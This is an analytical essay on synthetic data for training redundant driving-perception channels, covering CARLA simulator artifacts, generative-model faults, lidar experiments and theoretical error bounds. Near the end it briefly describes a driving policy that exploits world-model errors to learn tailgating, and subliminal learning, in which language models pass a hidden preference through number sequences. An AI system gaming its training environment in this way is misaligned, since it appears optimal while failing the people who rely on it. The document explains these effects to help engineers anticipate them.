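In both experiments, people chose the rare event. Another approach lets software search for dangerous scenes. A diffusion model trained on normal traffic produces a scene x with probability p(x). Guidance pushes each denoising step toward scenes with a higher danger score r(x), for instance a shorter time to collision. Ideally, this changes the distribution to

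q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ r(x)),

where λ is the strength of the guidance.

Zeng and Dong raise two objections to this. First, the danger score is only a proxy for real danger, so a scene may score high even if it is physically impossible or the people in it behave unrealistically. Second, guidance may collapse onto a narrow subset of corner cases. They argue both points without measuring them, but the formula shows how both can happen at once. In a hypothetical example, a traffic model produces three kinds of scenes, the third of which is a model error.

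| Scene | Danger score | No guidance | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in from the next lane | 1 | 90% | 71% | 0.2% |
| A car pulls out from behind a parked van | 2 | 8% | 17% | 2.6% |
| A car jumps sideways in an instant | 3 | 2% | 12% | 97.2% |

Weak guidance doubles the share of the useful rare scene. Strong guidance fills almost the whole dataset with erroneous jumps, which score highest because no real car could move that way. A filter could delete these jumps, but it couldn't add the variety that the generator failed to produce, so the few remaining scenes would nearly all be of one kind.

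The first objection applies less to M4World and OpenLongTail, because their rare events come from real recordings and neither method searches for dangerous events. The second objection applies to M4World in a different form. Its 500 clips vary the weather and surroundings, but the model's information about the load comes from fewer than five real clips. If those clips all showed leafy trees, the generated trucks would probably carry leafy trees too.

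### Why better coverage does not make channels more diverse

Coverage is a property of the training data, whereas diversity between channels depends on whether they fail on different inputs. A developer can improve coverage by giving both channels the same new scenes, but this gives neither channel information that the other lacks.

Training both channels on the same generated scenes can still be the right choice. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each missed 98 of the 99 truck boxes before training on the generated clips and each miss 30 afterward. Before training, they must have had at least 97 misses in common. Afterward they can have at most 30 in common, so joint misses fall by more than two thirds even if both channels now miss the same boxes. When both channels fail to detect nearly every instance of a situation, almost any training that helps them detect it makes the car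 safer.

The remaining risk depends on how many of the 30 misses the two channels share. They would share about nine if their misses were independent and all 30 if their misses were identical, but each channel's recall would be 69.7% either way. Cheng and colleagues trained one detector, so their result doesn't show how much the misses of two channels would overlap.

Sharing generated training data between channels is riskier when they already fail for different reasons. In a hypothetical set of 100 tree-hauling trucks, the camera channel misses 40 because it mistakes the branches for roadside trees, and the lidar channel misses 30 because its pulses scatter among the branches. Both channels miss only 12 of the same trucks. They then train on the same generated clips, which show only leafy loads. Each now misses 20 trucks, mostly those with bare trunks, and both miss 15 of the same trucks.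 Each channel has improved, but the car now overlooks 15 trucks instead of 12 because the lidar channel catches only 5 of the camera's 20 misses, compared with 28 of 40 before.

In this invented case, the two sensors' misses become more alike because the clips removed failures specific to one sensor but did not address the failures both share. Errors in the clips could add more shared misses. M4World uses one network to generate both the camera images and the lidar scans, so if it makes the load too short, it may do so in both.

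Before retraining, developers can check whether sharing the new scenes between channels is likely to help. If real recordings show that only one channel lacks a situation, they can retrain only that channel on the new scenes. If both lack it, they can adapt the generator separately for each channel, using different example clips. With fewer than five clips to divide, each channel would get less variety, so the developers would lose some coverage in order to gain diversity between them.

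## What a driving simulator gets wrong: CARLA as the worked case

When two channels learn from one simulator, the most important errors are those that affect both. CARLA is useful for tracing these errors because its code and documentation are public and researchers have compared its output with real recordings. It also often supplies data for more than one sensor. For *KITTI-CARLA*, Deschaud (2021) drove a virtual car through seven CARLA maps and recorded 5,000 frames in each, using a lidar and two color cameras placed as on the car that recorded KITTI.

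Many defects affect only certain releases of CARLA, which comes in two lines. The 0.9 releases run on version 4 of Unreal Engine, a video game engine, while 0.10.0 runs on version 5.5. In the project's announcement, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, MattRoweEAIF (2024) expected the two lines to coexist for the foreseeable future because much of the older content had not yet moved to the new engine.

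### Models, maps and traffic

A scene starts with 3D models that people build by hand. According to CARLA's *Content authoring*, a guide for release 0.9.15, modeling a detailed vehicle is complex and takes considerable skill, so the stock of models grows slowly. Release 0.10.0 dropped all but about a dozen vehicles. Those it kept include a fire truck, a bus and a mining machine, but no bicycle or motorcycle. A network trained only on the release's standard content would therefore have no examples of cyclists, whichever sensor it used. Of CARLA's numbered towns, only Town 10 was ready for the release.

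The 0.9 line also had gaps. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced the simulator's first wheelchair model and its first support for driving on the left. It recommends using the wheelchair model to keep networks from mistaking wheelchair users for cyclists. Before September 2025, camera and lidar channels trained on CARLA's standard content would both have lacked examples of wheelchair users, unless a developer had built a wheelchair model.

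CARLA's traffic manager then moves the vehicles through the scene. Marcus and colleagues, using release 0.9.15, found that vehicles moved quite uniformly by default, so they let cars exceed the speed limit by up to 30 km/h, follow each other at distances between 20 cm and 3 m, and drive up to 20 cm off the center of the lane. Cars also changed lanes at random and sometimes made U-turns. Some collided and blocked the road, which slowed the recording but added situations that ordinary traffic would not have produced. For a detector that processes one frame at a time, uniform traffic mainly limits the positions and angles at which cars appear and how they hide each other. These limits apply to every sensor on the recording car.

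Vehicle physics also affects the data, because a real car pitches when it brakes and leans when it turns, which tilts its sensors. A one-degree tilt shifts an object 50 meters away by almost 0.9 meters relative to the sensor. After Marcus and colleagues varied the traffic, objects in their data were still more centered than those in KITTI. They corrected this by randomly rotating the sensors during recording. Moving the recorded points afterward would not have worked, because a tilted sensor also captures different parts of each object. CARLA 0.10.0 has a new physics engine with more realistic suspension, and its Town 10 roads have potholes and speed bumps that shake the car. The release announcement does not compare the resulting motion with that of a real car.

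### Camera, lidar and radar data from the same scene

To simulate a camera, Unreal Engine renders an image and adds effects that imitate a lens and an image sensor. CARLA's *Sensors reference*, which documents the 0.9 releases, lists darkened corners, grain, glare around bright lights, automatic exposure, lens flares and blur at some distances. Release 0.10.0 improved the lighting, especially the light that surfaces reflect onto each other. However, it fixed the weather to daylight, so users could no longer change the clouds or fog, add rain, or move the sun to simulate night.

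CARLA simulates lidar independently of the rendered image, by sending a straight ray from the sensor for each laser and recording the first surface that the ray hits. For vehicles, that surface belongs to a separate shape, simpler than the detailed model in the image. CARLA's *Add a new vehicle* describes this shape, which both lidar and radar use, as needing only slightly more detail than the one that handles collisions. Users can replace it with a finer one, as CARLA's *Generate detailed colliders* explains. Otherwise, the lidar and radar channels learn the same coarse outline, while the camera channel learns the detailed one.

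In release 0.9.15, the rays also stop at windows, which real lidar pulses can partly pass through. Marcus and colleagues traced this to the simplified shapes of moving vehicles. Each shape has a single material, so the program cannot distinguish glass from metal. They built new shapes that kept the original materials. When a ray hit glass, their modified lidar sent a second ray from that point and recorded the first solid surface behind the glass.

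A real lidar also receives no signal from some of its pulses, depending on what they hit and at what angle. CARLA's model of this loss is much simpler. By default, it first deletes 45% of all points at random. It then assigns each remaining point a signal strength

I = e^(−ad),

where d is the distance in meters and a is 0.004. CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp*, the source file for this sensor, has no term for material or angle. If I is below 0.8, CARLA deletes the point with probability

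0.4 · (1 − I/0.8).

The strength falls to 0.8 at about 56 meters, so all loss within that distance is random. At 100 meters the strength is 0.67, and the additional loss is about 6%. On average, a black car and a white van at the same distance lose the same share of their points, although a real lidar may get far fewer returns from the black car. *LidarDescription.h* in the Unreal Engine 5 version of CARLA has the same defaults, so this simplification is not limited to the 0.9 releases.

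CARLA also captures all points in one lidar measurement at a single instant, an error that affects only the lidar. A real lidar that turns ten times per second takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan, and a car at 72 km/h moves two meters in that time.

Simulated fog can make the camera and lidar seem more independent than they are, because real fog can weaken both at once. The *Sensors reference* describes the attenuation rate a as a lidar setting and does not connect it to the weather in the scene. If a developer adds fog to the images without changing this setting, the lidar scans stay as they would be in clear air. The camera channel would then miss pedestrians that the lidar channel still detected, and a test of both channels on such scenes would overstate the benefit of redundancy.

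The radar model, which the project's source reference calls a "ray-cast based Radar sensor", is the simplest of the three. According to *RadaRays* (2023), a paper on radar simulation for robots, CARLA casts rays in random directions and copies the distance and relative speed of whatever they hit. It does not model waves that bounce off several surfaces before they return, which in real radar data can make objects appear where there are none. A proposed code change on GitHub defines the speed as the object's relative velocity projected onto the line from the radar to the object. Each detection consists of two angles, a distance and a speed, without the strength of the echo. A steel barrier and a person therefore differ in the simulated data only in their shape and motion, whereas a real radar would usually receive a much stronger echo from the steel.

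### Labels that every channel learns from

CARLA stores a 3D box for each vehicle, and developers use these boxes as the correct answers in training. In release 0.9.15, some vehicle models have boxes of the wrong size. Marcus and colleagues replaced these boxes with ones that a script reconstructed from many simulated lidar scans of each vehicle.

A wrong 3D box usually produces a wrong camera label too. CARLA's *Bounding boxes* tutorial, written for the Unreal Engine 5 version, projects the eight corners of the 3D box into the image and draws a rectangle around them. If the 3D box is too long, the rectangle will often be too wide. The camera channel then learns the wrong size from the label, even if the image shows the car perfectly.

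If parked cars are part of a map, CARLA does not register them as traffic, so it leaves them unlabeled when it returns boxes for the moving vehicles. A developer who overlooks this trains every channel to treat those cars as background. Marcus and colleagues recovered the missing boxes from the map's parking layer and from the objects' names.

The opposite error is labeling something the sensor cannot detect. The tutorial's code labels every vehicle within 50 meters ahead, including any behind a building. Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2024), in *Improve Bounding Box in Carla Simulator*, call such labels ghost boxes and trace them to the usual method, which collects the coordinates of all objects on the map and converts them to the sensor's point of view. Training on ghost boxes could teach a channel to report cars where it has no evidence of any.

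One remedy is to keep only the objects that a simulated lidar has hit. Chaar and colleagues point out that lidar lacks precision for distant objects. If the camera channel is trained on the same filtered labels, a distant car that is visible in the image but received no lidar points counts as background. The camera channel would then learn to ignore the same cars that the lidar channel is likely to miss. This effect follows from how the filter works, but no experiment described here measured it.

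CARLA also assigns each object a class based on the folder that holds its 3D model. Everything in the pedestrian folder is labeled a pedestrian, both in the camera's class labels and in the output of the semantic lidar, a simulated lidar that returns the class of every point. One misplaced file would therefore mislabel the same object for both sensors.

### How much the lidar defects cost on real data

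Marcus and colleagues measured the effect of several of these defects in *Synth It Like KITTI*. They generated about 15,000 frames with nine CARLA maps, used roughly half for training, and trained a Voxel R-CNN car detector on each of eight variants of the data. This detector divides the space around the car into small cubes and uses the lidar points in each to find other cars. The variants had the same kind of randomized traffic and scenery and differed only in the simulated sensor or the boxes.

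The group then tested each detector on real KITTI data. A predicted 3D box counts as correct if it overlaps a real one by at least 70%, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. This is strict enough that a perfectly centered box 13% too large in each dimension counts as an error, because its overlap is only 1/1.13³, or about 69%.

The detector also gives each box a confidence. As the confidence threshold falls, the detector finds more of the real cars (higher recall), but a larger share of its boxes is usually wrong (lower precision). Average precision summarizes this trade-off as

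AP = (1/40) · Σ P(k/40), for k = 1 to 40,

where P(r) is the best precision that the detector achieves while finding at least the fraction r of the cars. Results are usually multiplied by 100. A detector that finds 60% of the cars without a false alarm, and never finds the others, scores 60. One that finds every car, but with one false alarm for each at every threshold, scores 50. A score therefore can't be converted into the miss probability p that the calculation of joint failures needs.

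The table gives results for KITTI's "moderate" category, which includes partly hidden cars. For the last two columns, the group first fine-tuned the detectors on real KITTI frames.

| Simulated data for training | Test on CARLA | Test on KITTI | KITTI, after 400 real frames | KITTI, after the full real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rays stop at the first surface | 86.89 | 53.95 | 80.11 | 82.65 |
| Rays pass through glass | 89.53 | 62.77 | 81.39 | 82.61 |
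| The same, with CARLA's larger boxes | 93.18 | 37.27 | 81.52 | 83.32 |
| Points taken from a depth image | 89.35 | 61.77 | 80.45 | 82.82 |
| Two-part sensor | 89.61 | 64.29 | 81.64 | 82.84 |
| Two-part sensor with noise | 89.48 | 64.22 | 80.15 | 82.82 |
| Two-part sensor with simulated intensity | 89.88 | 55.53 | 80.09 | 82.58 |
| Two-part sensor with lost signals | 89.44 | 62.77 | 80.51 | 83.15 |
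| Real KITTI data only | | 82.90 | | |

Letting the rays pass through glass raised the score on real data by 8.82 points. With CARLA's usual rays, every training car has solid windows. In real scans the windows are largely holes, which help a detector recognize a car. The depth-image variant supports this explanation. It takes its points from a simulated depth camera, which ignores transparent objects by default, and it reached almost the same score.

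The two-part sensor imitates the Velodyne lidar on the KITTI car, which has two optical centers. One covers a narrower range of angles, so it puts more lidar points on distant objects. Using this sensor raised the score by another 1.52 points. Adding random noise to the positions of the lidar points made almost no difference, as the group expected, because the cubes absorb small shifts. The group reports one score for each variant, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

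Together, the glass and the two-part sensor closed about 36% of the gap between the usual CARLA lidar and real training data. The rest may come partly from other errors in the lidar model and partly from the scenery, vehicle models and traffic, which would also affect a camera channel. Marcus and colleagues did not test these separately. They note that comparable datasets with more and less variation in the environment are hard to produce because CARLA does not run exactly the same way every time. The measured defects are therefore mostly specific to the lidar, and the effect of defects that all sensors share remains unknown.

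The group offers one indirect comparison. In an earlier project called CADET, Brekke and others trained a different detector on CARLA data without these modifications, and that detector scored 29.4. The variant with the larger boxes scored only 37.27 despite the added variation in traffic and scenery. Marcus and colleagues take this as a sign that the sensor model matters more than the variation. This is weak evidence, since the earlier detector had an older design and used camera images as well.

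### A cue that exists only in the simulator

Real lidars also measure intensity, the strength of each returned signal. Number plates reflect strongly, for example, which helps a detector recognize cars. Because CARLA's own value depends only on distance, Marcus and colleagues wrote a replacement. It calculates a base brightness B from the gray value G of the same spot in the camera image, then reduces it according to the angle at which the ray hits the surface:

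B = r₁G + r₂, and I = B · (**N** · **L**)ⁿ.

**N** is the direction the surface faces, and **L** is the direction back to the sensor. The software draws r₁, r₂ and n at random within fixed ranges. With G = 0.5, r₁ = 0.4, r₂ = 0.25 and n = 2, a surface facing the sensor returns 0.45, and one turned away by 60 degrees returns 0.11. The group added further effects, such as differences between vehicles and very bright reflective surfaces, and adjusted the ranges until the average intensity was close to KITTI's.

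On CARLA's own test data, the detector trained with these intensity values scored 89.88, the highest of all those with corrected boxes. On real data it scored 55.53, 8.76 points below the same two-part sensor without intensity and almost as low as the original lidar with its solid windows. Marcus and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a pattern in the simulated intensity that real intensity does not have.

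Two other results support this conclusion. One variant used the same intensity model only to decide which points to delete, without passing the values to the network. It scored 62.77, so most of the damage came from the values. In a reverse test, a detector trained on real data scored 75.36 on CARLA scans with simulated intensity and 76.06 on those without. The simulated values were apparently realistic enough for a detector trained on real ones. A detector trained only on simulated values could rely on regularities in the formula, which improved its results in the simulator but misled it on real data.

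No test on CARLA data could have revealed this problem, because that data also contained the false cue. A team choosing among the corrected variants by simulator score would have picked this one.

The formula also links the two sensors in a way that real hardware does not. A lidar supplies its own light, so a shadow on a car hardly changes the returned signal. In the formula, a shadow darkens the camera image, which lowers G and weakens the simulated return. A lidar channel trained on these values can therefore learn errors in the rendered lighting that would otherwise have affected only the camera channel. The change was intended to make the lidar data more realistic, but it also gave the two channels another shared source of error. Whether they would then fail on the same real cars is untested.

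### Box sizes and real frames

The largest effect in the experiment came from the labels. With identical lidar points, the detector scored 62.77 when trained on smaller boxes and 37.27 when trained on CARLA's boxes, even though the script had already corrected the known errors in CARLA's. The remaining difference may exist because KITTI's cars are smaller than CARLA's, or because the people who labeled KITTI drew their boxes closer to the visible points.

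Marcus and colleagues imitated both by shortening each box by 0.2 + 0.25d meters, where d is the box's length minus the length spanned by the lidar points inside it. If a car's box is 4.5 meters long and the points span 4.1 meters, the new box is 4.2 meters long. If the lidar hit only the rear and the points span 0.9 meters, the new box is 3.4 meters long. They reduced the width in a similar way and the height only slightly.

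The larger boxes hardly affected whether the detector found the cars. When only the rectangles in the image were scored, the detector got 80.80 with the larger boxes and 80.72 with the smaller ones. Solid windows lowered this score to 74.95, so they made some cars harder to find or outline. When a vehicle has to decide whether to brake, failing to find or outline a car is probably more dangerous than getting its size wrong, although a wrong length or width can still lead to a wrong estimate of the distance or the free space.

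Further training on about 400 real frames removed most of these differences. All eight variants then scored between 80.09 and 81.64, including those with larger boxes and simulated intensity. The group did not train a detector on the 400 frames alone, so it is unclear how much the synthetic data contributed to these scores.

With the full set of real frames, the scores ranged from 82.58 to 83.32, compared with 82.90 for real data alone. Only two variants, the one with larger boxes and the one with lost signals, scored above that baseline. In the "hard" category, all eight scored above real data alone, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Part of this small advantage may come from the extra training, an objection Zeng and colleagues raised against similar results with generated images.

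Fine-tuning therefore seems to correct artifacts that affect common objects. The network can learn about windows and box sizes from every real car, and 400 KITTI frames contain roughly 1,500 cars, by the dataset's averages. The same frames contain fewer than 100 cyclists and perhaps no wheelchair users, so fine-tuning on them can probably correct much less of what a network has learned about rare road users. *Synth It Like KITTI* reports results only for cars.

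### Which channels each artifact reaches

The table below shows which of the three channels would learn each artifact if all of them trained on CARLA data. The entries follow from how CARLA produces the data. Only the effects of glass, simulated intensity and box size were measured, and only for a lidar channel.

| Artifact | Release | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wheelchair users | Before 0.9.16 | yes | yes | yes |
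| No bicycles or motorcycles | 0.10.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform traffic | 0.9.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Too little sensor tilt | 0.9.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong box sizes | 0.9.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Unlabeled parked cars | 0.9.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Coarse vehicle shapes | 0.9 releases | no | yes | yes |
| Windows as solid surfaces | 0.9.15 | no | yes | probably |
| Signal loss that ignores material and angle | both lines | no | yes | no |
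| Less accurate reflected light | 0.9 releases | yes | no | no |
| No echoes via several surfaces | 0.9 releases | no | no | yes |
| Intensity based on the camera image | added to 0.9.15 by Marcus and colleagues | source of the values | yes | no |

Using different sensors helps with the artifacts in the lower half of the table. A camera channel can recognize a car whose windows cause errors in the lidar channel, and badly rendered reflections don't affect the lidar channel. The artifacts in the upper half come from the scene or the labels, so they remain no matter which sensors a team combines.

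Lidar and radar work on different physical principles in a real car, but CARLA simulates both by casting rays at the same simplified shapes. Lidar and radar channels trained on this data would probably share more errors than camera and lidar channels, even if real lidar and radar seldom fail together.

Release 0.9.16 can make the camera data less dependent on Unreal Engine. It connects CARLA to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA generative model that turns a CARLA video into many versions with different buildings, vehicles, weather or light. This can replace the rendered look that all CARLA images share. But the positions of the road users still come from CARLA's traffic, and so do the bounding boxes if a developer keeps the original labels. If the model changes a vehicle's shape, those boxes may no longer fit the image, and the lidar scan still shows the original vehicle. The new images also carry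 any errors the generative model has learned.

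## What a generative model puts into its data

An engineer who finds that CARLA's cars have solid windows can find and replace the shapes responsible, but a generative model stores no such shapes. Its output comes from numerical weights that nobody can read as a description of a car, so developers usually discover its errors only by examining that output. Researchers have found four kinds of fault in it: regular traces in the pixels, too little variety, wrong details on objects, and impossible motion or physics. Most of the measurements come from image classifiers, not driving systems, and some faults matter more to a camera channel than to a lidar channel.

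### From noise and a prompt to an image

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that developers add to an image, usually to its compressed code. For a code z₀ and random noise ε, the noisy code at step t is

z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The value a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases, so noise gradually replaces the image. The network also receives the step t and a caption. To generate an image, the software removes noise, often in about 50 steps, and a decoder then enlarges the finished code into the image.

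The prompt takes effect through guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt (ε₁) and once without it (ε₀), and the software exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε₀ + w · (ε₁ − ε₀).

If the two estimates for one number in the code are 0.30 and 0.20, a guidance strength w of 1 gives 0.30, and a strength of 7.5 gives 0.95. *Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) examined this setting in Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator whose default strength is 7.5. The images were largely incoherent at a strength of 1, but at 7.5 they were well lit, strongly colored and professionally composed, unlike many ordinary photographs.

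### Regular traces in the pixels

The decoder applies the same operations across the whole code, so it can leave a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. To reveal such patterns, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, used a filter to remove noise from each image and subtracted the result from the original, leaving a faint residue. They then calculated how strongly each pixel in the residue correlated with pixels at a given distance, and averaged this over 1,000 images. The pattern repeated every 4 pixels when the decoder enlarged the code by a factor of 4, and every 8 pixels in a similar model with a factor of 8. All the generators they examined left artifacts, although strong JPEG compression could hide them.

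A generator can also pick up a trace from its training data. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and often leaves a grid of faint edges between them. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in the output of two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs, all compressed at the same JPEG quality. Models of the same two types produced no grid after training on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs in which the grid is barely visible.

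One of the two models works on compressed codes and the other directly on pixels, so the JPEG grid came from the photographs and not from a particular design. Using a different generator for each of two camera channels could therefore still leave the same trace in both, if the generators had learned from the same recordings. A lidar generator would not reproduce a JPEG grid, but it could plausibly reproduce a regular error in the scans it learned from, such as one caused by a miscalibrated laser.

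A network can use traces of the generator as a false cue if they appear mainly with the object it should detect, as with computer-drawn cars pasted onto photographs. In the M4World experiment, nearly all the clips of tree-hauling trucks were generated, so the detector could have learned to recognize these traces instead of the truck. It found most of the boxes marking real trucks, so it can't have depended on such a cue alone.

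Compression also destroys real detail. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) passed real photographs through the encoders and decoders of three generators without generating anything new, then trained classifiers on the results and tested them on unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%. It fell from 51.6% to about 37% when they filtered the images to keep only fine detail, and by less than two points when they kept only coarse detail. A distant pedestrian may be only a few cells wide in the compressed code, so this loss could matter more for detecting people far ahead than for classifying photographs in which one object fills the frame.

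The group also compared texture with shape in fully generated images. One classifier used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. Another used only depth maps, which contain no color or texture. The gap between training on synthetic and real images was much larger for the patches than for the depth maps. This is encouraging for a camera and lidar pair, because a lidar mainly measures shape and would avoid many errors in texture. But a network had estimated the depth maps from the images, so the experiment did not test generated lidar scans.

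A generative model can also leave traces that are not visible patterns. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect in language models that they called subliminal learning. For instance, a model made to favor owls generated plain sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model. A perception network seldom starts from the weights of the generator that supplies its images, so these results give little reason to expect the effect in perception networks. Any network can learn from JPEG grids and wrong textures, whatever weights it starts from.

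### Too little variety

A generator can produce convincing individual images but too little variety among them. Marwood and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,200 generated images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on real photographs. It classified 26.3% correctly when the training images were generated at the default guidance strength, and 43.4% when they were generated at a strength of 2.5. A classifier trained on real images classified 80.8% correctly.

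Variety here is the average squared distance of a class's images from the class's center, measured with a network that represents images with similar content by similar numbers. At the default guidance strength, variety was 41% of ImageNet's, and at a strength of 2.5 it was 69%. Adding random words to the prompts, such as "ugly" or "partially occluded", raised it to 84%, but accuracy rose only to 45.3%. More variety therefore helped but did not close the gap. Lower guidance also made the images less glossy, so variety alone may not explain the improvement.

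Newer generators are not necessarily better in this respect. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, prompted only with the class name. The table shows how well classifiers trained on some of these image sets did on real photographs and on new images from the same generator.

| Source of the training images | Release | Real photographs | New images from the same source |
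|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Newer models tend to place one sharp object in the middle of a plain or blurred background. The images are attractive and easy to classify, but a network learns little from them about objects in clutter. The decline also appeared in object detection, where average precision was 20.2 with real images, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image.

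The group measured how the generated images were distributed using coverage and density. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby, and density counts how many generated images lie close to real ones. If all the generated dogs resemble three of ten real dogs, coverage is 30%, however many dogs the model generates, but density can still be high. Accuracy on real photographs tended to be higher where coverage was high and density low. Prompts of two or three detailed sentences improved both coverage and accuracy, especially for the newer models, but barely improved the textures. The group wrote those prompts by describing real photographs, which a developer with a coverage gap may not have.

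The collapse to 9.9% probably overstates the problem for driving data. Driving generators usually receive the road layout and the position of each object, which makes their instructions more like a detailed caption than a single word. But a box marked "pedestrian" doesn't specify whether the person is a child, is crouching or is carrying a ladder. If the model fills in the most typical details, a million generated pedestrians may include hardly any crouching children. Unlike a wrong texture, a missing posture would affect a generated lidar scan as much as an image.

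### Wrong details on recognizable objects

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) separates this fault from generator traces, using models that are now several years old. Stable Diffusion had learned from a public collection of about two billion captioned images, so a developer who wants pictures of aircraft can generate them with the model or search the collection for real ones. The group did both and fine-tuned a general image network on each set.

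On a test of recognizing exact aircraft types, the network scored 64.9% before fine-tuning. It scored 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 synthetic images and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved real images. It needed 500,000 synthetic images to match the result from 15,000 real ones. On all five tests in the study, retrieved images did at least as well as synthetic ones.

Many of the generated aircraft had errors that mattered for this test. An Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but the generated ones often had other arrangements. To separate these errors from the traces the model leaves in the pixels, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting images carried the model's traces but, at moderate noise levels, still had the right engines and wheels.

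On the aircraft test, even slight processing of this kind lowered accuracy, so the artifacts alone did harm. At a noise strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the processed photographs had strong artifacts but correct engines. Training on them still worked much better than training on fully synthetic images, so the content of the images also mattered. Wrong details may not explain the whole gap, because the processed photographs also kept the composition of real ones. They remained better training data than the synthetic images even at strengths that damaged the engines.

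On ImageNet's broader classes, the processing had little effect until the strength reached 0.5. Most driving detectors also use broad classes, such as car or pedestrian, so a wrong hubcap will rarely matter. Other details, such as a police officer's raised hand or an open car door, can decide what the vehicle should do. A wrong brake light would affect only a camera channel, but a door of the wrong shape could affect both camera and lidar channels if the same mistake appears in the lidar data.

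Sometimes the model draws the wrong object. Marwood and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a "drake", which in ImageNet is a male duck, and it drew the musician Drake. If software takes the label directly from the prompt, every channel that trains on the image gets the same wrong label.

### Implausible motion and physics

An image generator learns what shadows usually look like instead of calculating where they fall, as a simulator does. Corvi and colleagues cite studies that found mismatched shadows and reflections in diffusion images and attributed them to the lack of an explicit 3D model of the scene. A world model must also get movement right. If it moves a car one centimeter too far in the same direction in every frame, the car is a meter out of place after 100 frames. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain in longer simulated scenes.

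A generative model's errors are probably largest in the situations developers most want to generate. *ReSim* (2025), a paper on world models for driving, describes collecting varied hazardous driving movements in the real world as infeasible. A model trained mainly on careful driving has few examples of what happens after a sudden swerve, so it has to extrapolate.

These errors become more serious when a network learns to drive inside the model. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy for comma.ai, a developer of driver-assistance software, in two simulators built from real recordings. One shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint, and the other is a learned world model. Both are closed-loop, so the policy's decisions affect what it sees next. The group then deployed the policy in real cars, and believes it was the first to do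 so with a policy trained this way in a world model.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that a policy trained in a world model can learn to exploit the model's inaccuracies, so that its actions appear optimal there but fail in reality. In a hypothetical example, a world model tends to make the car ahead fade away when the gap becomes very small. Tailgating then causes no collisions in training, so a policy rewarded for progress without collisions learns to drive too close.

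A perception network can learn false cues from individual frames, but it can't exploit a model in this way because it doesn't choose what happens next. A policy can steer training toward scenes where the model is wrong, so the danger is greater for redundant planners than for redundant detectors. If two planners learn in the same world model, both could learn to tailgate, even if one receives camera images and the other lidar scans.

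### When synthetic error predicts real error

These faults would be fairly easy to manage if developers could detect them by testing on more synthetic data. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) analyzes what such tests can establish for a two-class classifier. Its theory assumes that an input has the same correct label whether it is real or synthetic.

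In the favorable case, the synthetic data contains every kind of input that occurs in reality, and no kind is more than C times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. Let K be the average difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the true ones on synthetic inputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they agree. The same average on real inputs is then at most C · K, and the network's error rate on real data exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

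√(2 · C · K).

With K = 0.0002, the limit on the real error is 2% for C = 1 and about 6% for C = 10. Better training lowers K and therefore this limit.

If some real inputs have no counterpart in the synthetic data, no value of C is large enough. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can then be almost perfect on synthetic data and wrong on nearly every uncovered input. More synthetic data doesn't help, because this network gives the same answers on synthetic data as a network that is also right on the uncovered inputs.

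The error can again be bounded if the network's output can't change abruptly. Suppose the network classifies an image as "pedestrian" when its score is positive, the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between images, and a correctly classified synthetic image scores 2. Then the classification can't change within a distance of 4 from that image. If the true label doesn't change within that distance either, the network also classifies every real image there correctly. The additional error is at most the probability that a real image lies outside all such neighborhoods. Few developers could calculate this bound for a large perception network.

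To find out which case resembles practice, Odunlami and colleagues used four current generators to re-create photographs of big cats and bears from detailed captions, producing 32,200 images. Another network could tell the generated images from the real ones with almost perfect accuracy. The group takes this as evidence that the two kinds of image hardly overlap, although many generated images look like photographs.

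Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, tested whether this ease of separation comes only from small pixel errors. They blurred and shrank images or reduced them to outlines and maps of object parts, and trained new classifiers each time. The classifiers nearly always still separated real from generated images. With faces, they failed only after extreme reductions, such as shrinking an image from 256 by 256 pixels to 4 by 4. The differences therefore extend beyond texture, and a channel that uses only shape may still be affected by them. But the same classifiers could also detect barely visible changes to handwritten digits, so their ability to tell two sets of images apart doesn't show that the difference would harm a detector.

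Odunlami and colleagues next tested the worst case by training a network on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and reached 99.25% on real ones. The experiment proves that such a network can exist and that no synthetic test would expose it, though ordinary training would almost never produce one.

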